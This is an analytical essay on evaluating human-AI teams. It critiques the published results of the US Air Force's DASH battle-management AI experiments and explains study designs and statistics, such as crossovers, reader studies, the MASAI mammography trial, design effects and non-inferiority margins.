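In July 2025, six companies and a military team built tools to choose the best available weapon system for a target. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, the software made recommendations in under ten seconds, produced 30 times more options than human-only teams, and was about as accurate as people. The final demonstrations compared human-only with human-machine performance, but these figures are for the software alone.

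The published speed figures vary widely. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, Col. John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team that leads the sprints, put the improvement at sixteenfold. Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, another senior member of the team, said that people produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes and the AI produced ten in roughly eight seconds, which makes the AI 120 times faster at producing a set of plans. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) compares plans produced per unit of time and gets a factor of 400.

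None of these figures includes the time a crew needs to check the AI's plans and choose one. If that takes four minutes, the order goes out after about four minutes instead of 16, which is only a fourfold improvement. One battle manager told DefenseScoop that the whole process took about 10 minutes in the baseline run and was much faster with the AI. This comparison is the relevant one because it covers the whole process, but he gave no time for the run with the AI.

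Claude also said that the AI's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". His example, in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was a plan to use an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather. This is consistent with the finding that software and people were about equally accurate, since people make mistakes too. But equal error rates don't mean the errors are equally easy to catch. Subtle errors take more expertise to correct, as Breaking Defense points out.

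The choice of scenario made such checking harder. Maj. Gen. Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's command-and-control programmes, argues in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* that people can check an AI with a narrow job because they know roughly what its results should look like. The DASH 2 scenario included Army missile batteries, Navy destroyers, space systems and cyber capabilities. One battle manager said he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems. A battle manager like him may benefit greatly from an AI that suggests a satellite he hadn't considered, but he is less likely to notice if the suggestion is wrong.

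Developers often sat beside the operators during 45-minute simulations and used their comments to improve the tools. This is a good way to build software, but it fits the software to those operators and that kind of scenario. A fair final test would freeze the software and use new scenarios. About 70% of one tool's recommendations were valid, and the claim that one fix would have raised this to more than 90% is a projection. Evaluators would also need to run the corrected tool on new problems to confirm that figure.

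### DASH 3: 48% against 97%

The third sprint, in September 2025, produced the most widely quoted result. Teams built tools to generate whole courses of action, including the aircraft, refuelling and other support each would need. Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that people typically took about 19 minutes and that 48% of their plans were "viable and tactically valid". The software was up to 90% faster, and 97% of the best tool's plans were valid.

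The difference of 49 percentage points is between the AI alone and people alone. Operators also used the tools, and one of them, Lt. Ashley Nguyen, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" that gave her a good starting point. But the account doesn't include a score for the plans that operators finished with the AI's help, and that score can't be calculated from the AI-only and human-only scores.

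There are also good reasons to think that 48% understates what trained people can do. Ohlund says in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* that the organisers deliberately took operators outside their normal training and gave them one hour to solve problems involving several kinds of forces. Most participants had trained for air operations. One was a relatively junior airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare, such as jamming enemy radar. In service, a specialist might handle that part of the plan.

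The problems ranged from ordinary Air Force work, such as planning an airstrike, to protecting a disabled Navy vessel. The Air Force could show how much unfamiliarity mattered by reporting human scores separately for ordinary and unfamiliar problems. If people produced valid plans 75% of the time on ordinary problems and 30% on unfamiliar ones, a single figure of 48% would not accurately describe their performance on either kind.

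The operators also worked without their usual data. Their real networks are classified, so the organisers used unclassified approximations that outside companies could work with. People and software received the same briefing, about 20 pages that included the commander's intent and spreadsheets on missiles and jammers, but the developers of the best tool had reformatted every spreadsheet and translated the written passages into a form their software could use. The operators often forgot or misremembered what they had read.

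Ohlund explained the gap by saying that "the computer does not forget". That is a real advantage, but a printed table of missile ranges also keeps information available. If the operators had received the same information in a clear, searchable form, they might have closed part of the gap without an AI.

Stress is harder to judge. The organisers were right to want operators to make decisions under pressure, because that is when they would use the tool. One reason to use an AI is that stress doesn't affect it, but the person who checks its plans will still be under pressure. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a stressed crew with the AI will do as well as the AI alone.

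The 97% figure also doesn't show whether developers had fixed the weather errors seen in DASH 2, because the DASH 3 simulation didn't fully include weather. Organisers introduced some of its effects by hand, such as closed airfields and delays, but a tool could handle these correctly and still send an infrared weapon into cloud.

### Why the best of six tools looks too good

Comparing the best tool with typical people inflates the result because the best score in a group usually includes some good luck. Suppose six equally good tools each produce valid plans 80% of the time, and judges score 20 plans from each. The tools will average 16 valid plans, but some will happen to get 17 or 18 and others 14 or 15. The highest of the six scores will average about 91%, and there is roughly a 35% chance that at least one tool will score 95% or more.

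To find the average of the highest score, write F(k) for the chance that one tool gets k plans or fewer right. All six tools get k or fewer right with probability F(k)⁶, if their results are independent. The average highest number right is then:

- 20 − [F(0)⁶ + F(1)⁶ + … + F(19)⁶] = 18.1 out of 20, or 91%

With 200 plans from each tool, luck matters less and the average best score falls to about 84%. DASH 3 also had a seventh team, from the Air Force. Adding its tool to the 20-plan calculation still gives about 91%.

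Luck of this kind can't explain the whole gap in DASH 3. If each of the six tools produced valid plans only 48% of the time, the best score on 20 plans each would average about 62%, far below 97%. The best tool was almost certainly better at producing valid plans than the unaided operators under those conditions. But its true rate may be lower than 97%, and the Air Force would learn little about a typical tool from that figure. A commander who wants to use the best tool should have evaluators pick it on one set of problems and measure it on another. If evaluators report the best tool's result from a single round, they should also report the best human crew's result.

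### MASH and the 2026 DASH

In May 2026 the Air Force combined the functions from the first three sprints in one experiment, called MASH. Each simulation linked three tools from different teams. One proposed actions, another matched weapons or other capabilities to those actions, and the third built the full plan.

This is closer to real work than a test of one function, because an early error can make every later step wrong. If three tools are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors that nobody corrects, only about 73% of plans will be error-free.

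In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026), battle manager Capt. Adam Sochia said that a week earlier his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking, but with the tool it completed five or six in that time. That implies about ten minutes per tasking, but the team had also had a week's practice, during which developers sitting directly behind the operators kept changing the software. The official account reports a "remarkable increase" in the volume and quality of plans in the second week, which could have come from the practice or the software changes. Ohlund told DefenseScoop, in *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, that the data analysis was continuing and that early trends resembled those of the previous sprints.

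The Air Force announced the results of another DASH in September 2026, in Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*. A Space Force officer led a crew that included Air Force battle managers. The researchers assessed baseline runs and runs with the companies' tools, and showed the measurements to operators and developers during each trial. This helps people improve a tool quickly, but in a final evaluation it could lead operators to work towards the numbers on the screen. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* reports that researchers also collected workload data, but neither account gives any figures.

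| Experiment | Unaided condition | AI-alone condition | Joint condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 | Run as a baseline; no raw scores published | Problems answered, valid solutions and errors, relative to people | Decision time, relative to the baseline |
| DASH 2 | About 16 minutes for three plans | Under 10 seconds; 30 times more options; errors on a par with people | Run, but no scores published |
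| DASH 3 | About 19 minutes; 48% valid | Up to 90% faster; best tool 97% valid | Operators' impressions only |
| MASH | One captain's estimate | No scores published | One captain's estimate |
| DASH announced in September 2026 | Run, but no scores published | No scores published | Run, but no scores published |

Only DASH 1 produced a published, measured gain over unaided humans, and that gain was in speed. None of the experiments produced a published gain over the AI alone. Dr Elizabeth Frost, a research psychologist at the Air Force Research Laboratory who worked on the sprints, told the Dayton Daily News that human-machine teams "will be able to outperform any person or machine working independently". She may be right, but the published results don't test this claim. They show only that the software did some things faster or more accurately than people.

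### What the public accounts leave out

For DASH 3, the public accounts omit several facts that a reader needs to interpret the two percentages:

- how many operators and crews took part, and how many plans they produced
- who judged the plans, and whether they knew which came from software
- what made a plan "viable and tactically valid"
- how the other tools scored
- how much the scores might vary by chance.

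The uncertainty depends heavily on the number of plans. If the operators produced 25 plans and 12 were valid, the 95% confidence interval around 48% runs from about 30% to 67%. If they produced 250 and 120 were valid, it runs from about 42% to 54%. Both intervals assume that each plan is an independent test, but a crew that misunderstands a jammer may make the same mistake in every plan, so the true uncertainty could be greater. It wouldn't erase the gap between 48% and 97%, but it matters to a manager who wants to know whether a tool would save one planner or five.

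The definition of validity also matters. Nguyen's "80% solutions" still needed work, yet nearly all of the best tool's plans counted as valid. She may have been using a different tool, or judges may have accepted plans that were possible in principle but that operators wouldn't have sent to a pilot without changes.

No technical report that fills these gaps appears to be public. War on the Rocks' *The Machine Staff*, an essay from late 2026, cites the 97% and 48% figures to argue for smaller military headquarters. It warns that the winning company had prepared the data and that the sprint lasted only two weeks, and it proposes a pilot at one headquarters. A pilot is the right next step because the DASH 3 figures can't show how well a smaller staff would work with the AI. To test this, the pilot would need to compare the existing staff with a smaller one that has the tool.

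### The Air Force's reply

Ohlund accepts most of the limits of DASH 3, and described several of them himself. He defends the difficult scenario as a deliberate choice. The Air Force wants its battle managers to combine air, space, naval and cyber capabilities, and most of them haven't trained to do that. Unprepared people are a reasonable baseline for measuring how an AI would help in a sudden crisis for which nobody has trained. But a manager who uses the result to plan ordinary air operations will probably expect too much from the tool.

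The other part of the reply is that the sprints are a way to develop software quickly and learn what to ask companies for. Claude said that a tool for real use would take longer than two weeks to code, because developers need time to add checks. According to Ohlund, none of the six companies' tools in DASH 3 was ready for operational use, and none was meant to replace human planners. Generating courses of action is also only one of 13 steps in producing a plan that a force can execute. Even if software got each step right 97% of the time, with errors independent and uncorrected, only about 67% of plans would be free of errors.

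This is a good answer to the criticism that the sprints were not full trials, since a rough baseline may be enough for choosing which ideas to develop. The same answer is a weaker defence of the public claims. Col. Jonathan Zall, another officer on the project, said in the Department of War account that DASH 2 had "proved human-machine teaming is no longer theoretical". To support a claim about teaming, the Air Force would have to publish how the teams performed. It may already have the data, since its researchers measured operator performance and workload during that sprint.

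### A redesigned DASH 3

The Army's CADET project offers a useful precedent. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016) describes the tool, which turned a commander's outline into a detailed plan of up to 500 actions in about 20 seconds. The planner then reviewed and edited the result, and typically had a satisfactory plan within 5 to 30 minutes. A human staff of three or four usually needed two to eight hours. In the project's experiments, a planner with CADET worked far faster than a human-only staff and produced plans of comparable quality. Timing only the software would have missed at least 93% of the time the planner needed.

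A new DASH 3 could keep the sprint as it was and add a separate evaluation afterwards:

1. **Choose the tool and freeze it.** The evaluators use the sprint's results to pick a tool. They then stop all changes to it and write new problems that its developers haven't seen.
2. **Form realistic crews.** Each crew includes the specialists who would help with such a plan in service, and its size stays the same with and without the AI.
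3. **Prepare people as well as software.** Everyone practises in the simulator until their scores level off. The unaided crews get their usual planning software and the reformatted data in searchable tables.
4. **Run all three conditions.** Every crew solves some problems with the tool and others without it, in an order that varies between crews. The evaluators also run the tool alone on the same problems and score the plan it ranks first.
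5. **Keep the pressure equal.** Crews in both conditions get the same deadline, radio traffic and interruptions.
6. **Score the crew's order.** Judges who don't know its source decide whether the order is valid, using written criteria. A problem with no valid order by the deadline counts as a failure.

The problems should include both ordinary air operations and unfamiliar work with other services, with separate results for each. The evaluators should also have some crews work without the AI from the original 20-page briefing. This extra condition would show how much people gain from better data alone. The results might look like this:

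| Condition | Problems with a valid order by the deadline |
|---|---|
| People with the original briefing | 50% |
| People with the reformatted data | 65% |
| People with the tool and the reformatted data | 85% |
| Tool alone | 90% |

The team does 35 percentage points better than people using the original briefing. But 15 of those points come from reformatting the data, which the Air Force could do without buying the tool. The team's gain over a fair human baseline is therefore 20 points, which is still a strong reason to adopt the tool. The team also does 5 points worse than the tool alone, so the evaluators should look at the plans people changed or rejected.

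Reformatting takes time, and new information will arrive during a real operation. The evaluators should therefore change a detail, such as the range of an enemy missile, halfway through some problems and supply the change as an ordinary written message. If a developer has to reformat the message before the tool can use it, the evaluators should include that delay in the joint score.

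## Running the study and calculating the difference

Evaluators commonly use four study designs to compare teams with and without an AI. From roughly least to most realistic, they are the crossover in a simulator, the reader study on past cases, the randomised trial in service and the comparison of field records. More realistic designs usually give evaluators less control over the comparison, though a large trial in service can provide much of both realism and control.

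### The simulator crossover

In a crossover study, half the operators start with the AI and half without it, and then they switch, so evaluators can compare each operator's scores with and without the AI. Suppose the AI adds 10 points to an operator's score, and practice adds 6 points to whichever session comes second. Operators who start with the AI will score 4 points higher with it than without it, and those who start without it will score 16 points higher with it. Averaging the two differences gives 10 points, which is the AI's effect without the practice effect.

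| Group | First session | Second session | Joint minus unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts without the AI | 60, unaided | 76, with the AI | +16 |
| Starts with the AI | 70, with the AI | 66, unaided | +4 |

The average of 16 and 4 is 10, the AI's true effect. Evaluators who ran only the first group, as in DASH 1, would report 16.

Some studies described as crossovers don't balance the order of the conditions. In *Time-Intensity Curve parametric imaging as a novel quantitative biomarker*, a study of an ultrasound display, eight physicians judged 62 cases with ordinary images and later judged the same cases with the new display added. The new display always came second, so any benefit from practice would be measured as a benefit of the display.

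Balancing the order doesn't correct for what operators learn from the AI and remember when they later work without it. If this learning is worth 4 points to the operators who start with the AI, their unaided score rises from 66 to 70. Their difference falls to zero, and the average gain falls from 10 to 8. Evaluators can check for this by comparing only the first sessions, before anyone has anything to carry over. In the example, that gives 70 − 60 = 10. This comparison is less precise because it compares different people.

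A *washout period* is a gap between sessions that lets people forget particular cases. After it, a controller may forget that the third aircraft had a radio failure but will still have any skills picked up earlier, so operators still need to practise beforehand.

They also need different scenarios in the two sessions, because people remember a dramatic emergency for much longer than a scan. Evaluators can write scenarios in pairs, with the same number of aircraft and conflicts and the same warning time, but different call signs, directions and weather. One scenario in a pair may still be harder, but if half the operators get each version with the AI and half without it, the harder one lowers both averages equally.

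A simulator crossover gives good evidence of how the AI affects these operators' performance in these scenarios. It can also include emergencies that nobody would stage with real aircraft. But operators in a simulator expect something to happen, and a two-day study can't show how they will use the tool after six months.

### Reader studies in radiology

Radiologists can judge real past cases without affecting any patient. In a *multi-reader, multi-case* study, several clinicians read a set of scans with and without the AI. The design is *fully crossed* when every reader reads every case. If 10 radiologists each read the same 200 scans both ways, the evaluators get 4,000 readings.

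The current US guidance is the FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), from the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices. It covers software that marks suspicious areas on an image, but not software that only sorts cases by urgency. Its recommendations aren't binding, and the FDA lists them as final. They include:

- *Comparison*: readers without the AI are generally the most relevant control.
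- *Readers*: they should resemble the clinicians who will use the device. A few colleagues from one clinic may not.
- *Cases*: they should be separate from those used to develop the software.
- *Order*: evaluators should randomise readers, cases and reading conditions.
- *Washout*: sessions in which people read the same cases should be at least four weeks apart, unless the developer has data to support a shorter gap.
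- *Reference standard*: the clinicians who decide what each scan really shows should not also be readers in the study.
- *Analysis*: evaluators should fix the main measures before starting, and the stated uncertainty should cover variation between readers and between cases.

At a rate of 6 cancers per 1,000 women screened, evaluators would need scans from about 16,700 women to get 100 cancers. The FDA therefore allows *enrichment*, which means including a larger share of scans with disease than screening would produce. It also allows a stress test of unusually difficult cases. It advises against choosing cases by how well the software did on them, since a developer could then fill the test with those the software got right.

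Enrichment can change how people read scans. A radiologist who finds cancer in one of every three scans will look harder, and may recall more women, than one who finds it in one of every 170. The study can still compare aided and unaided reading, but its scores won't match the hospital's. If the AI helps mainly with difficult cases, a stress test will also exaggerate its average benefit.

### Advice before or after the operator's own view

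An AI can show its advice from the start or only after the operator has recorded a judgement. The FDA calls these concurrent and second reading, and recommends testing whichever one clinicians will use.

Second reading gives evaluators an unaided and an aided answer to the same case within minutes, so they don't need a washout period. But the aided answer also benefits from a second look. To separate this benefit from the AI's effect, evaluators can ask some readers to look again without the AI. If accuracy rises from 70% to 74% after a second look alone and to 78% after a second look with the AI, only 4 of the 8 percentage points come from the AI. The first answer can also be less accurate than it would otherwise be, because people may take less care when they know they will get help.

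*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) tested both timings. Eight sleep clinicians marked brief disruptions of sleep in overnight recordings, with the AI's help either from the start or as a check on their own work. When the clinicians used the AI as a check, a version that explained its output gave a median improvement of about 30% over one that didn't. Using the AI as a check also improved the total counts, which matter most for diagnosis. But it took longer, and most of the clinicians preferred to have help from the start.

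The clinicians scored significantly better with the AI than without it when judged against the clinical standard used to train the AI. That standard favors the AI, which learned how the people who set it mark recordings. A competent clinician trained elsewhere may mark them differently and score lower. Kraft and colleagues also scored everyone against a consensus of several annotators, which is a useful precaution whenever experts disagree.

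In an operations room, the choice of timing also affects whether a controller can meet the deadline. A controller with two minutes to act may not have time to write down a plan and then compare it with the AI's.

### A randomised trial in service: MASAI

A randomised trial run in a live service measures the effect of AI on ordinary work. The largest trial of AI in cancer screening so far is MASAI, which ran in Sweden's national breast-screening programme. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published its main result in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (January 2026).

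Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups, and later excluded 19. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan, which is normal practice in Europe. In the other group, an AI system sent low-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, and highlighted suspicious areas. At least one radiologist read every scan, so MASAI compared the joint condition with the unaided condition and did not test AI alone.

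The main outcome was the rate of *interval cancers*, which screening didn't find and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. They are often more aggressive than cancers found at screening. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) had already reported the detection and workload figures.

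| Outcome | With AI (53,043 women) | Standard reading (52,872 women) | Comparison (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) | Ratio 1.29 (1.09–1.51) |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 | Ratio 1.08 (0.99–1.17) |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 30.5% | 25.5% | Ratio 1.19 (1.04–1.37) |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 | 44.2% fewer |
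| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) | Ratio 0.88 (0.65–1.18) |
| Share of all cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% | p = 0.031 |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% | p = 0.88 |

The trial was a test of *non-inferiority*, that is, of whether reading with the AI was worse than standard reading by more than a margin fixed in advance. The margin was 20%, so the confidence interval for the ratio of interval cancers had to stay below 1.20. Its upper limit was 1.18, so reading with the AI was non-inferior.

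The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so this result doesn't establish that the AI reduced them. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) still presents the difference as a 12% reduction, and Hall's *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI* (2026) refers to "significant decreases". An expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, correctly calls the fall non-significant.

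The evidence for better detection is stronger, but it also needs careful interpretation. Doctors found 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the control group, counting both screening and the following two years, although randomisation should have given the groups about the same number. Screening with the AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Chance may account for part of the difference. Some of the extra cancers may have been early ones that would otherwise have been found more than two years later, and others might never have caused harm.

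Finding harmless cancers raises the share of cancers that screening finds. If the AI had found 65 harmless cancers and made no other difference, screening would have found 327 of 420 cancers, or 77.9%, compared with 73.8% in the control group, without preventing any interval cancers. Most of the extra invasive cancers were small and had not reached the lymph nodes, which the European panel takes as a sign of real benefit. Later screening rounds should help show whether the extra cancers were harmless, because cancers found early should be missing from the AI group in those rounds.

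Planned early analyses can look less conclusive than the final one. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the interim analysis of 80,033 women gave a detection ratio of 1.2 with p = 0.052. The researchers reported this as evidence that detection had not fallen, and continued the study. If they had been free to stop at the first favourable result, the chance of a false success would have risen with each additional analysis.

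MASAI is good evidence for adopting this arrangement in a similar programme, but it tested only one AI system with one type of mammography machine in one country, and the radiologists were moderately to highly experienced. It also changed both the number of readers and the information they saw, so it can't show how much each change contributed. The main result came out more than three years after the last woman enrolled, and by then a hospital may be buying a newer version of the software.

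Other screening trials made different comparisons. In ScreenTrustCAD, also in Sweden, the AI acted as an independent reader and radiologists could not see its results, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains. According to the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, replacing one of two radiologists with the AI gave a detection ratio of 1.04, and the AI alone gave 0.98, both of which were non-inferior. In AI-STREAM, a Korean study in which one radiologist read each scan, radiologists found 13.8% more cancers with AI support. The review averages the results of MASAI and these two studies but advises against using the average because the studies compared different things.

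An air traffic organisation could also run a randomised trial, but it should randomise days rather than flights. Rerouting one flight with SMART leaves space for others, so the tool would affect flights in the control group. The FAA could decide at random each morning whether planners use the tool that day. The unit of analysis would then be the day, so a 90-day validation period would provide about 45 observations with the tool and 45 without, regardless of the number of flights.

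### Records from ordinary use

Field records come from ordinary work and can cover far more of it than a trial can. But workers or their managers choose who uses the AI, so users may differ from non-users.

Driving is a useful example because insurers record claims for large numbers of vehicles. *Automatic emergency braking* applies the brakes when a collision is imminent. Suppose an insurer compares front-to-rear crashes in cars of the same model and year, some with this system and some without. Older drivers buy the system more often and crash less often.

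| Drivers | With automatic braking | Without it | Difference in rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 48 crashes in 8,000 vehicle-years | 50 crashes in 5,000 vehicle-years | 40% lower |
| Younger | 36 crashes in 2,000 vehicle-years | 150 crashes in 5,000 vehicle-years | 40% lower |
| All | 84 crashes in 10,000 vehicle-years | 200 crashes in 10,000 vehicle-years | 58% lower |

The system reduces crashes by 40% in both age groups. The overall figure of 58% also includes the effect of having more older drivers. Analysts can remove this effect by comparing drivers of the same age, or by using a statistical model that adjusts for age, mileage, location and claims history together.

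Researchers can't adjust for something nobody recorded, such as how closely a driver follows the car in front, but they can check for such differences by looking at crashes that the system can't prevent. Suppose that after adjustment, cars with automatic braking have 52% fewer front-to-rear crashes but also 20% fewer crashes while reversing. The system doesn't work in reverse, so the 20% difference suggests that its buyers are more careful or drive less. Dividing 0.48 by 0.80 gives 0.60, which lowers the estimated reduction to 40%. This correction assumes that care and mileage affect both types of crash equally.

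*Partial automation*, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises, is harder to assess. Drivers turn it on mostly on motorways in good weather, where crashes per mile are already low. A manufacturer who compares miles driven with the system on and off is therefore partly comparing motorways with city streets. A fairer method compares all driving by people whose cars have the system with all driving by people whose cars don't. This comparison also includes any harm from drivers who become less attentive after turning the system off.

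Cars with partial automation usually have automatic emergency braking too. The comparison cars should also have it, or analysts will credit partial automation with preventing crashes that emergency braking prevented. Analysts should count claims separately from repair costs, since a damaged sensor can make a minor collision expensive. Records of when partial automation was on would help explain the result, but insurers may not have them.

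Screening programmes also produce field evidence. The European panel cites two non-randomised studies. In one, detection was 17% higher with AI and false positives were 32% lower. In the other, detection was 18% higher. These results point in the same direction as MASAI's, but the women, the machines or the radiologists may have differed between the groups. A more accurate scanner, for example, could also raise detection.

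### Taking paired differences

Evaluators should use the pairing in the analysis as well as the design. Suppose six crews each solve a set of problems with and without a planning tool, and the evaluators record each crew's average time, in minutes, to produce a valid order.

| Crew | Unaided | With the tool | Minutes saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| B | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| C | 13 | 11 | 2 |
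| D | 15 | 11 | 4 |
| E | 16 | 14 | 2 |
| F | 18 | 15 | 3 |
| Average | 14 | 11.5 | 2.5 |

The crews differ a lot in speed, but every crew saves between one and four minutes. The standard deviation of the six savings is 1.05 minutes. Dividing it by the square root of 6 gives a standard error of 0.43 minutes, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 3.6 minutes saved.

If the evaluators ignored the pairing and treated the 12 averages as coming from 12 different crews, the interval would run from −1.0 to 6.0, so they could not rule out that the tool slows crews down. The average saving is the same in both calculations, but the unpaired one includes differences in speed between crews in the uncertainty about the tool.

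### How much 1,000 decisions are worth

A thousand decisions by 20 operators provide less information than one decision each from a thousand operators, because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other.

The *within-operator correlation* measures this resemblance. It is 0 when two decisions by one operator are no more alike than decisions by different people, and 1 when all of an operator's decisions turn out the same way. The loss of information is:

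- Design effect = 1 + (decisions per operator − 1) × correlation
- Effective number of decisions = total decisions ÷ design effect

With 20 operators, 50 decisions each and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45. The 1,000 decisions therefore provide as much information as about 290 independent decisions (1,000 ÷ 3.45). If 78% of the decisions are right, treating them as independent gives a 95% margin of error of 2.6 percentage points. The correct margin is about 4.8 points.

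Collecting more decisions from the same operators doesn't help much. If the correlation between decisions by the same operator is 0.05, 20 operators can provide at most as much information as 20 ÷ 0.05 = 400 independent decisions, however many they make.

Cases also vary in difficulty, so if all 20 operators face the same 50 cases, one unusually hard case will produce many of the errors. Suppose two operators' decisions on the same case also have a correlation of 0.05. This adds 19 × 0.05 to the design effect, raising it to 4.40 and reducing the effective sample size to about 227 decisions.

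| Operators | Cases each | Total decisions | Effective number, allowing for operators | Effective number, allowing for operators and cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 290 | 227 |
| 40 | 25 | 1,000 | 455 | 241 |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 336 | 290 |
| 40 | 50 | 2,000 | 580 | 370 |

Doubling the operators while halving the cases adds almost nothing once evaluators account for cases, although it looks like a large improvement if they consider only operators.

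In a crossover, evaluators should use the correlation between an operator's *gains*, because stable differences in skill between operators cancel out. This correlation may be smaller than the one between scores, but it won't be zero if the AI helps some operators more than others. A *mixed-effects model*, a standard statistical method, estimates the gain together with the variation between operators and between cases. If no statistician is available, evaluators can average each operator's gains and analyse those averages, as with the six crews, but this allows only for variation between operators, not between cases.

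The same problem can affect very large datasets. *Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?* uses 320,329 X-rays from 155,503 people in Japan, or about two each. Two X-rays of the same person are not independent, and neither are thousands of readings by the same 13 screening physicians.

Evaluators need an estimate of the required number before they start. Khosravi and Huo give a formula for an organisation that requires gains over both the human and the AI:

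- Tasks needed = (1.645 + 1.282)² × variance of the paired difference ÷ (gain − required gain)²

The two constants give at least an 80% chance that both comparisons succeed and limit the chance of false success in each to 5%. Suppose the paired difference has a standard deviation of 0.6, and the true gain in the harder comparison is 8 percentage points, where the required gain is zero. The evaluators then need 8.57 × 0.36 ÷ 0.0064, or about 482 independent decisions. If each operator makes 50 decisions and the gains have a correlation of 0.05, they need about 1,660 decisions from 34 operators. If the true gain is 4 points, they need four times as many.

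### Better detection or more alarms

A crew can catch more hazards simply by raising more alarms. If it flagged every aircraft on the screen, it would miss no hazards. Evaluators therefore need separate measures of how well a crew distinguishes hazards from harmless situations and how readily it raises alarms.

A common measure of ability is *d′* ("d-prime"). Evaluators convert the share of hazards caught and the share of harmless situations flagged into positions on a normal curve, written z, and subtract:

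- d′ = z(share of hazards caught) − z(share of harmless situations flagged)

| Condition | Hazards caught | Harmless situations flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 80% | 10% | 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12 |
| With tool A | 90% | 20% | 1.28 + 0.84 = 2.12 |
| With tool B | 90% | 10% | 1.28 + 1.28 = 2.56 |

Both tools raise detection from 80% to 90%. Tool A only makes the crew more willing to raise an alarm, which a supervisor could also do by telling them to be more cautious, whereas Tool B improves the crew's judgement.

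In radiology studies, readers often rate each scan, for example from 0 to 100, and evaluators plot the share of cancers caught against the share of healthy patients flagged at every possible cut-off. The result is the *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve. The area under it is the chance that a random scan with cancer gets a higher rating than a random scan without. An area of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

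The FDA recommends a measure based on this curve as part of the main analysis. It also asks for the two rates calculated from readers' actual decisions about whether to recall a patient, because a better curve doesn't help patients if clinicians put the cut-off in the wrong place.

Another approach is to equalise the number of alarms before comparing detection. The review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* describes a simulation in which researchers set the AI's threshold in advance so that a radiologist and the AI together would send as many scans for discussion as two radiologists do. In MASAI, the AI group had 83 more recalls, 76 more cancers found and almost the same rate of false alarms, which is much closer to tool B than to tool A.

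Ability doesn't determine which setting is best, because misses and false alarms do different amounts of harm. In 1,000 situations with 20 hazards, the unaided crew misses 4 and raises 98 false alarms. With tool A, it misses 2 and raises 196. The tool therefore prevents 2 misses but adds 98 false alarms, which is worthwhile only if a miss does more harm than 49 false alarms.

An enriched test would make tool A look much better. If 500 of the 1,000 situations were hazards, tool A would prevent 50 misses and add 50 false alarms. Evaluators should therefore use the miss and false-alarm rates from the test to recalculate the number of each error at the frequency of hazards in service. Those rates may also change when hazards become rare.

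If the people responsible for the operation can't agree on how much worse one kind of error is than another, evaluators can report the ratio at which the decision changes. A manager may not know whether a missed conflict is as bad as 200 false alarms or 2,000, but will probably be sure that it is worse than 49.

### Setting a non-inferiority margin

Sometimes an organisation wants an AI for its speed or lower workload, and needs to know only that safety won't suffer. No trial can prove that two ways of working are exactly equal, so the evaluators choose a margin, the largest drop in safety they would accept. They declare the AI non-inferior if the confidence interval for the difference rules out a larger drop.

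The margin should be the largest loss that the people who bear the harm would accept in return for the benefit. Patients and doctors can judge it more easily as a number of events than as a percentage. In MASAI, the control group had 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women, so a 20% increase would be about 35 more per 100,000. They can weigh that number against the 44% reduction in readings.

The margin must also be smaller than the benefit of the present system. Suppose a second controller reduces missed conflicts from 30 to 20 per 10,000 flights, and an organisation wants to replace that controller with an AI. With a margin of 50%, the AI could pass while missing 30, as many as one controller working alone. To keep at least half of the second controller's benefit, the margin can't exceed 25%.

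The simplest way to abuse the margin is to make it generous or to choose it after seeing the results. MASAI would have failed with a margin of 15%, so it matters that the researchers fixed theirs beforehand. A hospital that wants a stricter standard can apply its own margin to the published interval.

Running the study carelessly also favours the AI in this kind of test, because it makes the two groups look alike. Suppose a tool increases missed conflicts by 30%, but half the controllers assigned to it never turn it on. The trial will show an increase of about 15%, and with enough data the tool could pass a test with a 20% margin. Evaluators should therefore report how many people used the tool as intended and also analyse their results separately.

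Losses within the allowed margin can accumulate over successive versions. If an organisation replaces its system three times and each new version causes 18% more errors than the last, every version passes a 20% margin, but the final one causes 64% more errors than the original. Later versions should also be tested against the original standard.

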